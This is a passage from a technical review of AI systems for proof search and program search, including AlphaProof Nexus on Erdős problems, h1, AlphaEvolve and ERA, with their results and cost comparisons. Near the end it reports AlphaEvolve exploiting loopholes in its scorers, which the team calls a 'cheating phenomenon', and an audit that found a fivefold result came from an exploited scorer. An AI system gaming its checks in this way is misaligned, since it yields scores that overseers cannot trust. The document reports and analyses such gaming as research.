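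AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems in a set covering the IMOs from 2000 to 2024. Its engine alone solved 16, and the other 26 needed constructions. Without tree search, the language model's most probable suggestion was enough to solve two of those 26, and 32 varied suggestions were enough to solve nine. Adding tree search and several different models solved the remaining 17.

Chervonyi and colleagues use an estimate that an average gold medallist would solve 40.9 of the 50 problems. AlphaGeometry 2 is therefore slightly better than a typical gold medallist on past geometry problems, but this does not show that it is better than the best human specialists.

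The language model may also be less important than the design suggests. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a program that added extra points at random solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry solved with a trained model. With simple rules for choosing the points, the program solved 28, and it solved the geometry problems of 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30, so its models and larger search probably helped with the hardest ones. But when the engine can check a construction in seconds, trying many mediocre constructions works nearly as well as having good ones.

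### What limits AlphaProof

AlphaProof is only partly an example of combining a generalist model with tree search. The network that guides the search is a specialist, pretrained on code and mathematics and then trained by attempting proofs in Lean. Gemini, the generalist model, was used outside the search to translate the training problems, generate candidate answers and write problem variants.

Hubert and colleagues think that the specialised training is probably too expensive for most academic groups, and that more efficient methods are needed because AlphaProof takes days on hard problems. They also caution that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, nearly all of which Mathlib already defines, while research mathematics often requires new definitions and theories. Lean can verify that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition was worth making. AlphaProof's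 reward favours short proofs of statements that someone else has chosen. Hubert and colleagues consider it an open question how a system could learn which statements are interesting.

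## General models and a proof checker, with and without a tree

By early 2026, general models could write long Lean proofs themselves, and Google DeepMind had built AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which Gemini could do so with or without AlphaProof's help. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) compares four versions of the system on problems that no one was known to have solved. The comparison helps show whether a strong general model still needs a tree search around it.

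### Four agents

Each agent starts with a Lean file that states a theorem and has the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. The model can edit only marked parts of the file, so it can add lemmas and proof steps but cannot change the theorem.

In the basic agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem, makes a small edit and receives Lean's error messages. It repeats these steps until it ends the session. If the proof still has gaps, it writes its findings into the file as a comment, and the next session starts from that draft. Several copies can run at once, but they share nothing, and all stop when one finds a proof. This agent has no tree and no value function.

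Another version adds AlphaProof as a tool. Gemini breaks the proof into lemmas and sends the unproved ones to AlphaProof, which searches for a proof or disproof of each, typically with 400 simulations. In one run, AlphaProof proved all but one of the lemmas it received. Gemini classified the remaining lemma as too large a step and split it into three, and AlphaProof then proved everything.

The evolutionary agent has no access to AlphaProof but keeps a pool of unfinished proofs, or sketches, an idea from DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve. Each session develops one sketch from the pool, and the result joins the pool if it compiles. To decide which sketch to develop, the agent needs a value function for unfinished proofs, which Lean cannot provide. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven sketches at a time by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the program converts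 these rankings into Elo ratings. From the 64 best sketches, it picks the one with the largest value of

q + 0.2 · √N / (1 + v),

where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the program has picked it, and N is the total number of picks. This is the selection formula from the first section without the policy's probability. After 100 picks, a sketch rated 0.9 that the program has picked 20 times scores 0.995, while one rated 0.6 that it has picked twice scores 1.267 and goes next. Each sketch descends from an earlier one, so the pool is in effect a tree whose nodes are whole drafts instead of positions after single tactics.

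The full agent combines the pool with AlphaProof.

### Nine Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online catalogue of over 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. In February 2026, a public collection called Formal Conjectures had Lean statements for 353 of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353, with up to 3,000 sessions per problem, and it proved nine (2.5%).

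Each success cost a few hundred dollars in computation. That figure excludes the 344 failures, so it doesn't cover the cost of finding a solvable problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues call that search a significant investment in itself.

One of the nine proofs is short enough to retell. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however one colours the numbers from 1 to N red and blue, k evenly spaced numbers have the same colour. A question from 1981 asks whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent proved that the gap is at least k:

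1. Colour the numbers up to W(k) − 1 so that no k evenly spaced numbers share a colour. This is possible by the definition of W(k).
2. Add k more numbers one at a time. Colour each one red unless that would complete a red sequence of k + 1 evenly spaced numbers, in which case colour it blue.
3. This fails only if some new number x would complete both a red sequence, with spacing r, and a blue one, with spacing b. Each sequence must already include a newly added number, so r and b are both less than k.
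4. Going back b steps from x along the red sequence leads to x − rb. Going back r steps along the blue sequence leads to the same number, which would have to be both red and blue. That is impossible, so the colouring never fails.

The argument uses only elementary arithmetic. Some of the other proofs are more elaborate, but the team reports that successes were concentrated in fields where Lean's library is mature and problems often split into manageable parts.

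The agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes, and proved 44 of them (9%). Gemini had selected the 492 as interesting but not famous and as good candidates for automated proof, so the higher success rate does not mean the agent was better at this kind of mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues print two of the OEIS proofs and say that both conjectures had probably received little attention.

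### Earlier results and faulty statements

Some of the nine problems were easier than their open status suggests. Two are parts of problem 12, which Erdős and Sárközy posed in 1970 and several mathematicians had worked on. After the team published its proofs, it emerged that a small change to a construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both. An internal OpenAI model independently solved problem 846, and commenters on Bloom's site pointed out that the result also follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales. The statement listed under problem 26 is a generalization that Erdős never posed. The nine results come from seven numbered problems, because problems 12 and 741 each contributed two parts.

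The wording of the formal statements also caused trouble. The agent first solved problem 125 and part of problem 741 by reading "density" as natural density, which exists only if a set's share of the numbers up to N approaches a limit as N grows. The maintainers then changed the statements to what Erdős had probably meant, and the agent solved the new versions too. In another case, the agent proved a problem from Ben Green's list for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical work then turned up a possible counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that the counterexample was correct.

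Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which its system disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians have accepted the conjecture as a theorem for about two decades, but the Lean version was missing a hypothesis. Such errors are useful to find, and experts can check a statement much faster than a long proof. But a count of solved problems means little until someone has checked the statements.

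### The basic agent catches up

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent for the main run because simpler agents had done poorly on competition problems. Afterwards they tested all four agents on the nine statements that the full agent had proved. The full and evolutionary agents each made ten attempts per problem, with ten copies of Gemini working together. The basic agent and the version with AlphaProof each made 100 attempts with a single copy. The team sorted these attempts into groups of ten and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it succeeded.

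| Problem | Basic | With AlphaProof | Evolutionary | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (i) | 10/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| 12 (ii) | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| 125 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 5/10 |
| 138 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 10/10 |
| 152 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| The other four | 40/40 | 40/40 | 38/40 | 39/40 |
| Total | 79/90 | 80/90 | 62/90 | 72/90 |

The basic agent proved all nine at least once and succeeded more often overall than the full agent. On problem 125, however, it succeeded in only one group out of ten. If its true chance of success per group was 10%, there was about a 35% chance that all ten groups would fail, in which case it would have reproduced eight results instead of nine.

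The full agent compares somewhat better on cost. It was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, though only about half as cost-efficient on the others. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that it keeps an advantage on the hardest problems for now, but which problems are hardest depends on the agent. Problem 125 was the hardest for the basic agent. Problem 152 was the hardest for the full agent, and the basic agent did much better on it. The evidence for the basic agent's lead on problem 152 is also stronger than the evidence for the full agent's lead on problem 125. If the two agents were equally good, chance would produce a lead as large as the one on problem 152 about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 7% for the one on problem 125.

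We don't know how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved by itself, because the team never ran it on the 344 that the full agent failed to solve. It might have proved some of those. The team tested it only on the nine that the full agent had solved, which favours the full agent and makes the basic agent's results more impressive. But the basic agent got 100 attempts at problems already known to be solvable, whereas a mathematician with an open problem doesn't know whether the hundredth attempt is worth paying for.

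Adding AlphaProof's tree search to the basic agent made little difference to its success rate, although it lowered the cost on problems 12 (ii) and 125. Adding the pool of sketches without AlphaProof did not improve the agent on any problem and made it worse on some. That version is closest to the proposal in the first section, because general models both suggest the steps and estimate their value.

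Poor value estimates may be one reason. The team examined the highest-rated sketches for problems that the full agent had failed to solve. Many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and others relied on published results that do not exist. If the raters score such sketches above sketches without these flaws, the search will pursue dead ends, although the pool may not have contained any better sketches.

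The strength of the general model mattered far more than the choice of agent. With Gemini 3.0 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of 3.1 Pro, the basic agent proved none of the nine problems, and giving 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof did not help. AlphaProof alone also proved none, using about 64 TPU hours per problem, or roughly $140 at the prices the team used. However, it ran without the test-time reinforcement learning it had needed for its three proofs at the 2024 Olympiad.

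### Equal-model tests of a simpler design

Moalla and colleagues, mostly at Meta, asked whether a better-designed simple loop could match more elaborate systems. Their system, h1, resembles the basic agent but adds tools for searching Lean's library and testing fragments of a proof. Within a fixed number of turns, a model summarizes the verified progress and failed ideas, and h1 continues from the current file. It goes on until a checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. The program does not build a tree or tell the model to split up the problem.

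The most useful of their tests give h1 and a more structured system the same model and report what each one cost.

| Problems and model | h1 | More structured system |
|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% solved, $121 per success | Full AlphaProof Nexus agent: 76%, $317 per success |
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 of 672, $1.08 per problem | Goedel-Architect: 597 of 672, $1.47 per problem |
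| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 23, $43.92 per success | MerLean: 10 of 23, $118.35 per success |

Goedel-Architect arranges the lemmas of a planned proof in a dependency graph and assigns separate agents to prove them. MerLean also prescribes in code how the model should organize its work. FormalQualBench consists of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. In all three tests, h1 did about as well as the other system or better, and cost less. Moalla and colleagues did not compare h1 with the framework in *LEAP* (2026), which also uses general models in Lean and was tested on Olympiad and Erdős problems.

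The Erdős result depends on leaving out problem 125. Moalla and colleagues measured the cost per success, which is undefined for a system that never succeeds, and h1 failed all 16 attempts at problem 125. With that problem included, the average success rate would be about 69% for h1 and 72% for the full agent. h1's failures on problem 125 are hard to interpret because Lean ran out of time in every one. The full agent may have needed its search to find the argument, or it may have divided the proof into pieces that Lean could check more quickly.

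The loop's design can matter more than whether it runs inside a tree search. AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites the complete proof after each round of feedback instead of making small edits. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a limit of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. Almost any tree search would therefore look valuable compared with a poorly designed loop. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus had no library search tools, so its results may understate what Gemini could do without a tree.

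Moalla and colleagues had a strong incentive to tune h1 carefully, and they relied on published results for most of the rival systems. They also acknowledge that models may have seen some benchmark problems during training, which would narrow the gap between any two systems. This is less of a concern for the 2026 Olympiad, whose problems came out after the models. GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 proved all six in Lean for about $8 each, whereas AlphaProof proved three at the 2024 Olympiad.

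### Provers that kept the tree

Several systems still search explicitly over proof steps, mostly with smaller or specially trained models. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces their history. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) used a version of MCTS that encouraged it to explore new positions between tactics. Its successor, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, writes whole proofs instead. BFS-Prover-V2 still predicts one tactic at a time. It uses best-first search, which repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished branch and, unlike MCTS, does not average results.

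Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, shows how well the older approach could work at competition level. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that it combines a model trained for proof search with MCTS and a separate process that reasons in ordinary language, and that it reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Because these parts work together, we can't tell from this result how much the tree search contributed.

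Aristotle did worse in a test on longer material. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated the main results of two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean, proving 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. But the task was to formalize existing proofs, LeanMarathon's developers chose the papers, and nobody matched the costs, so the result is weak evidence about tree search itself.

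Reap, built by Wang and colleagues, runs an AlphaProof-style search inside Lean. Its network, Reaper-1, has only 1.7 billion parameters and learned from its own searches on about 25,000 competition problems. The reinforcement learning took 60 GPU days. Reaper-1 solved 79.9% of miniF2F-test within 32 attempts, compared with 76.6% for a model of the same size that writes whole proofs.

The two systems used different amounts of computation. For each problem, Reap could run up to 262,144 simulations, 8,192 per attempt, while the other model wrote 32 proofs. Reap also used a separate 8-billion-parameter model to pick out relevant theorems from Lean's library. Whole-proof models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored higher, at 86.1% and 84.6%. A gain of 3.3 percentage points is therefore weak evidence for the tree. The system does need little computation, though. Wang and colleagues tested all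 244 problems in about three hours on 32 GPUs, or about 24 GPU minutes per problem.

Model size seems to matter most on harder problems. Reaper-1 solved 21 of 660 PutnamBench problems, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model that is inexpensive by current standards, solved 598 of 672 in h1's loop without a tree.

Wang and colleagues also looked at how training changed the search. Later versions of Reaper-1 needed fewer steps per proof, but each step contained more operations and more calls to Lean's automatic solvers. The later versions also introduced useful intermediate claims more often, whereas earlier ones had made repeated small adjustments. Training therefore moved part of the work from the tree search into the individual steps. A general model that writes an entire lemma before checking it with Lean does much more of the work in a single step.

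### Does a separate search still pay?

One interpretation of these results, favoured by Moalla and colleagues, is that better general models make specialised search unnecessary. They appeal to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that benefit from more computation tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge of a field. When both systems used Opus 4.7, MerLean solved one more problem than h1. Replacing the model in h1 with its successor, Opus 4.8, put h1 ahead by 13 problems to 10. Moalla and colleagues concede that MerLean would probably have improved with the newer model too.

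The other interpretation is that search still helps on the hardest problems. The evidence is largely problem 125, which the full agent proved in half of its attempts, and the lower cost of problem 138. Two problems are weak support for a general claim, especially when problem 152 is evidence against it. But the systems with added structure may have their largest advantage on problems outside these tests. Nearly all the Erdős problems remained unsolved, and a test limited to the nine that were solved cannot show whether an agent would do better on the rest.

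The simple loops also search, but without building trees. Successful h1 attempts went through as many as 1,123 rounds of summary and revision and lasted up to 95 hours, and the model could switch approaches along the way. The program can also start over. Moalla and colleagues found that one long attempt was more efficient than several short ones at moderate budgets, while repeated attempts reached higher success rates with larger budgets. Independent attempts form the simplest possible search tree, with many branches at the root and none further down. These systems do without a separate program that evaluates unfinished proofs and decides where to look next.

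None of these studies tested the original proposal, in which a frontier model supplies the probabilities and values for an MCTS over proof steps. In AlphaProof Nexus, a small specialist network guided the search over tactics, while Gemini's ratings guided only the choice between whole drafts. Testing the original proposal would be expensive. AlphaProof often ran 4,000 simulations per problem, and if each one required a ten-cent call to a frontier model, a single search would cost $400, more than three times h1's cost per success on the five Erdős problems.

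## Searching for programs that score well

A tree search over computer programs can take larger steps than one over proofs, which needs thousands of model calls because each proof step is small. Each node is a complete program, a language model proposes an edit to it, and a computer runs the edited program to score it. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works this way, as does a Google system that writes scientific software. General-purpose Gemini models propose the edits in both, so both are closer than AlphaProof to what Legg and Hassabis had in mind.

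AlphaProof had to learn a value function for unfinished proofs, but in program search every node is a finished attempt with its own score. If one program packs circles into a square with radii that add up to 2.6340 and another reaches 2.6358, the second is better, and the search can build on it.

The score is a less reliable guide to where to search next, because it measures how good a program is now, not how good its descendants could become. A clumsy program with a new idea can score below a polished one that has no room left to improve, and a search that always edited the top scorer would never develop the new idea.

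Evolutionary search deals with this by keeping a varied population of programs and choosing parents from all of it. Tree search records which program came from which and uses scores and visit counts to choose the next one to extend, so that good programs with few descendants are also extended. The two methods are similar in that members of an evolving population, such as the pool of drafts in AlphaProof Nexus, also descend from earlier ones.

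### The loop in AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user has to provide: a function that scores programs, and a working first program with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The first program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
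2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program on easy tests first, and goes on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

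The database combines two older ideas from evolutionary computing. It divides the population of programs into "islands" that develop mostly separately, and it keeps the best program of each kind instead of only the best overall.

AlphaEvolve gets most of its edits from the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash and occasional, better ones from the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models, edited a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve edits files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. This fits the rule that a better policy needs less search, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

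The user also decides what the programs should do. To find a good arrangement of points, for example, a program could print the arrangement or search for one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a search mode, in which each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far. One slow call to a language model can then start a search that quickly tests millions of candidates. The programs that do well early on tend to make large, rough improvements, and later ones specialise in fine adjustments.

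### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The textbook method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method multiplies sums of entries and uses the products more than once. Two of the seven products are

p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

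The sum of p and q is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the result. This takes two multiplications, as in the textbook method, but p and q are each reused in another entry.

Strassen's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 49 multiplications. It treats each matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks and computes seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications.

AlphaEvolve searched for a program that could find a better scheme. It started from a standard optimiser, which takes a scheme with a given number of multiplications and random coefficients, and adjusts the coefficients until the scheme gives the right product. It scored each edited program on the lowest number of multiplications it achieved and the share of random starts that achieved it. The second measure rewards progress that the first would miss, because a program that finds a 49-multiplication scheme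 from three starts in ten is a better parent than one that finds such a scheme from one in ten.

In 15 rounds of edits, Gemini made several changes to the optimiser, including adding random noise and a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers. The resulting program found a scheme with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. Rounding the coefficients to whole or half numbers made the scheme exact. AlphaEvolve also improved the records for 13 other matrix shapes, but only matched the existing records for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices.

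Saving one multiplication in 49 reduces the total by about 2%, and the saving compounds when the scheme works on blocks within blocks. Matrices with 1,024 rows need five levels of blocks, which brings the saving to about 10%.

Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. They acknowledged that DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications, though only for arithmetic modulo 2, and that some other methods use fewer than 49 but do not work on blocks. They did not mention a closer precedent. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) point out that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result for complex numbers in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve.

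AlphaEvolve's claim to be first is therefore doubtful, but its scheme has proved more useful. According to later work that Dumas and colleagues cite, Kaporin's scheme cannot be rewritten without complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues rewrote AlphaEvolve's scheme using only fractions, so it now works in any number system that allows division by two.

Multiplications are also only some of the operations required. The 2025 version needs 315 additions and other simple operations at each level. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 5 October 2026) reduced this to 204. People made this improvement, starting from AlphaEvolve's discovery. For matrices with n rows, the total number of operations fell from roughly 10.8 n^2.792 to 7.4 n^2.792, while a common version of Strassen's method takes about 6 n^2.807. By these formulas, the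 2025 version would need fewer operations than Strassen's only above about 10¹⁷ rows, and the new one above about a million. Re-encoding the matrices first reduces the number of operations for both methods.

### Gains in Google's computing systems

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own software and hardware, where even a small saving is valuable. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run the next job. A machine that runs out of processors while it still has free memory cannot take more jobs, so the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each machine the score

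−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose that a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 4 processors and 40 GB free has m = 0.1 and scores −5.8, so the job goes to the first machine, which it uses evenly.

The rule did better than Google's existing one in a simulation with recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then introduced it everywhere, and measurements confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

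AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini by an average of 23%, which cut training time by 1%. It sped up a routine for the attention operation in transformers by 32%. Its change to a circuit in Google's AI chips was less significant, because other design tools found the same simplification independently.

In each case, AlphaEvolve improved on code that Google's engineers or their tools had already optimised. Novikov and colleagues compare its results with that existing code, but do not report what the engineers could have achieved with the same tests and a renewed effort. They say that work on the matrix routine took days instead of months. Google Cloud now offers the system to customers who can write a scoring function for their problem, according to its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

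### Sixty-seven problems in mathematics

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, reported testing AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system found the best known constructions in most cases and improved on them in several. Preparing a problem usually took the team a few hours at most.

AlphaEvolve is suited to finding examples, such as a dense packing of spheres, but cannot by itself prove that no better example exists. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 Olympiad. A contestant would also have had to prove that the arrangement is optimal.

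Some of its examples work for infinitely many cases. In one problem, the space is a grid with p points in each direction, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side return on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. With p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The first two terms were already known, so the improvement is small. Google's reasoning system Deep Think wrote a proof, and AlphaProof turned it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

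AlphaEvolve did worse on the related problem of Nikodym sets. For certain two-dimensional grids with q² points, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of them. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. When the team ran it again and told it that q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, it quickly found sets of nearly the right size and eventually matched the known result. Researchers couldn't give it such a hint for an open problem, because nobody knows what is possible.

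Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. They think it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

The design of the score made a large difference. In one problem, the aim is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because the count does not change when two cylinders move closer without touching.

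AlphaEvolve also exploited errors in its scorers, which the team calls a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can check this only at a limited number of points. The search can then find a function that is positive at those points but negative in between, and that violation gives it a high score. In other experiments, a cheap language model did part of the scoring, and AlphaEvolve exploited its mistakes.

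### Google's tree search over scientific software

In September 2025, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, presented ERA (Empirical Research Assistance). It writes programs for scientific tasks that have a numerical score, such as predicting hospital admissions. ERA chooses which program to edit next with a version of AlphaZero's selection rule. It picks the program with the largest value of

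R + (1/T) · √N / (1 + V),

where R is the program's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, T is the number of programs in the tree, V is one plus the number of the program's descendants, and N is the sum of V over all the programs.

If the tree has 100 programs, N is 1,000, and the best program has 20 descendants, that program's value is 1 plus a bonus of 0.014. A program without descendants gets a bonus of 0.158, so the search picks it before the best program if it ranks in about the top 14%. If the tree grows to 1,000 programs and N to 20,000, a program without descendants gets a bonus of only 0.071 and has to rank in the top 6%. The search therefore concentrates increasingly on its best programs.

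Unlike AlphaZero's search, ERA can select any program in the tree without starting at the root, and it passes visit counts but not scores up to a program's ancestors. Averaging scores would be less useful here because the user needs only one good program, however bad the others are. The formula also gives every program the same prior, 1/T. The language model is the policy when it writes an edit.

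One of ERA's tasks was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. A program for this task has to remove differences caused by equipment and procedures while keeping the biological ones. Aygün and colleagues ran ERA on one dataset and tested the resulting programs on six others, with over 1.7 million cells, from the public benchmark OpenProblems. Of 87 methods ERA wrote, 40 scored higher than every published method on the leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than ComBat, the top published method.

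People contributed many of the ideas. Nine of the 87 methods came from prompts that summarised published papers, and 55 others came from prompts to combine two earlier methods. The best program came from a prompt about a method called BBKNN. On its 429th attempt, ERA corrected the data with ComBat before applying BBKNN, and this combination accounted for part of the improvement. But ERA also beat the leaderboard without any advice, using a program similar to ComBat.

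In the COVID-19 task, the human competitors were dozens of expert teams that send weekly forecasts of hospital admissions to a project coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The project combines their forecasts into an ensemble, which is usually hard to beat. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble (lower is better). In a shorter test covering three weeks of forecasts, 14 of ERA's strategies beat the ensemble.

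The human teams had a harder task because they made their forecasts during the season. Aygün and colleagues ran ERA afterwards, on the data as of 1 May 2025. For each week's forecast, ERA used only data from earlier dates, but hospitals may have corrected those figures since the teams saw them. The result makes it plausible that ERA can outperform the experts, but only a season of live forecasts would establish it.

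### Search compared with repeated sampling

A simple alternative to either method is to ask the model for many independent programs and keep the best. Aygün and colleagues compared a search of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 independent ones, using five language models on the single-cell task and flu forecasting.

| Model | Single-cell, best of 1,000 | Single-cell, search | Flu error, best of 1,000 | Flu error, search |
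|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

The search did better in nine of the ten comparisons, with about an eighth as many programs. Results typically vary between runs by about 0.01 on the single-cell task and 1 on flu, so the differences for Claude on both tasks and for GPT-5 on the single-cell task could be chance. The other seven favour the search. Each call costs more in the search because the prompt includes an earlier program, but it would have to cost about eight times as much for the search to lose its cost advantage.

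The choice of model mattered about as much. On the flu task, independent samples from GPT-5 beat searches with three of the other four models. Aygün and colleagues expect that better models will make search unnecessary on tasks that are difficult now, but that search will remain useful on harder ones.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve without evolution, by giving Gemini the first program every time. This version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on a sphere problem, with three runs of each version. Such tests are uncommon elsewhere. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that improve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, which found that no developers had compared their system with a random search on the same budget.

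Several studies in 2026 made fairer comparisons. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate systems with two simpler methods, sampling programs independently and showing the model a random selection of its earlier programs. All of them did about equally well at finding mathematical bounds. Changing the space of programs to search, for example by formulating the problem differently, did improve the bounds. This may explain some of AlphaEvolve's success in mathematics. If each program already searches through millions of candidates, choosing which program to edit next could matter less than deciding to evolve search programs.

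*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found the opposite on the engineering problem of writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each method got 64 proposals from the same small Claude model, in ten separate runs. Independent sampling gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept improving.

These findings can all be correct, because the result depends on the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying both the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the method that ranked worst with a single run ranked best with forty. Developers usually report only one combination of run count and length, so their rankings may not hold at another budget. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) claims that a simple way of sampling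 edits beats both evolution and repeated sampling.

The evidence for building on earlier programs is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of choosing which ones to build on. ERA's advantage over independent samples is large for most models, but nobody has shown that its selection rule beats a simple loop that keeps editing the best program so far.

### When a higher score is superhuman

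A program that beats every human score is superhuman at its task only if the score measures what people want from the task. In Go the score does this by definition, because the aim is to win. The 48-multiplication scheme is nearly as clear, since algebra shows that it gives the right product and anyone can count the multiplications.

Most scores contain some error, so the program with the best score tends to be one whose error was in its favour. Suppose that 1,000 programs are equally good and that the scorer adds a random error to each score, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner will look 3.2 points better than it is, compared with 1.5 points if there are only ten programs. Testing the winner on new data corrects this, as Aygün and colleagues did with the six other single-cell datasets.

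New data do not help when the scorer has a loophole. If one edit in 10,000 exploits it, a search of 1,000 edits has about a 10% chance of finding such an edit, and a search of 100,000 will almost certainly find one. Evolution then spreads the exploit, because a program that uses it scores high and becomes a parent. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) describes an audit in which rerunning the candidate programs showed that a headline result, a fivefold improvement, came from an exploited scorer. Without that result, the ranking of the search methods on the task disappeared.

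A scorer can also work as written and still leave out something important. The single-cell benchmark uses 13 measures, some of which depend on labels that people gave the cells. A method that revealed a real cell type missing from those labels might get no credit. ERA also had the code for the measures in its prompt, whereas ComBat dates from 2007, long before this benchmark. ERA's programs score higher than the published methods on the benchmark, but biologists would have to use them to find out whether they are better for research.

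Google could check its scheduling rule against the real data centres, and human experts confirmed that the faster attention routine gives correct results for every possible input. In mathematics, the people who write the scorer have to notice which constraints it omits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to include.

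## Tree search over reasoning in ordinary language

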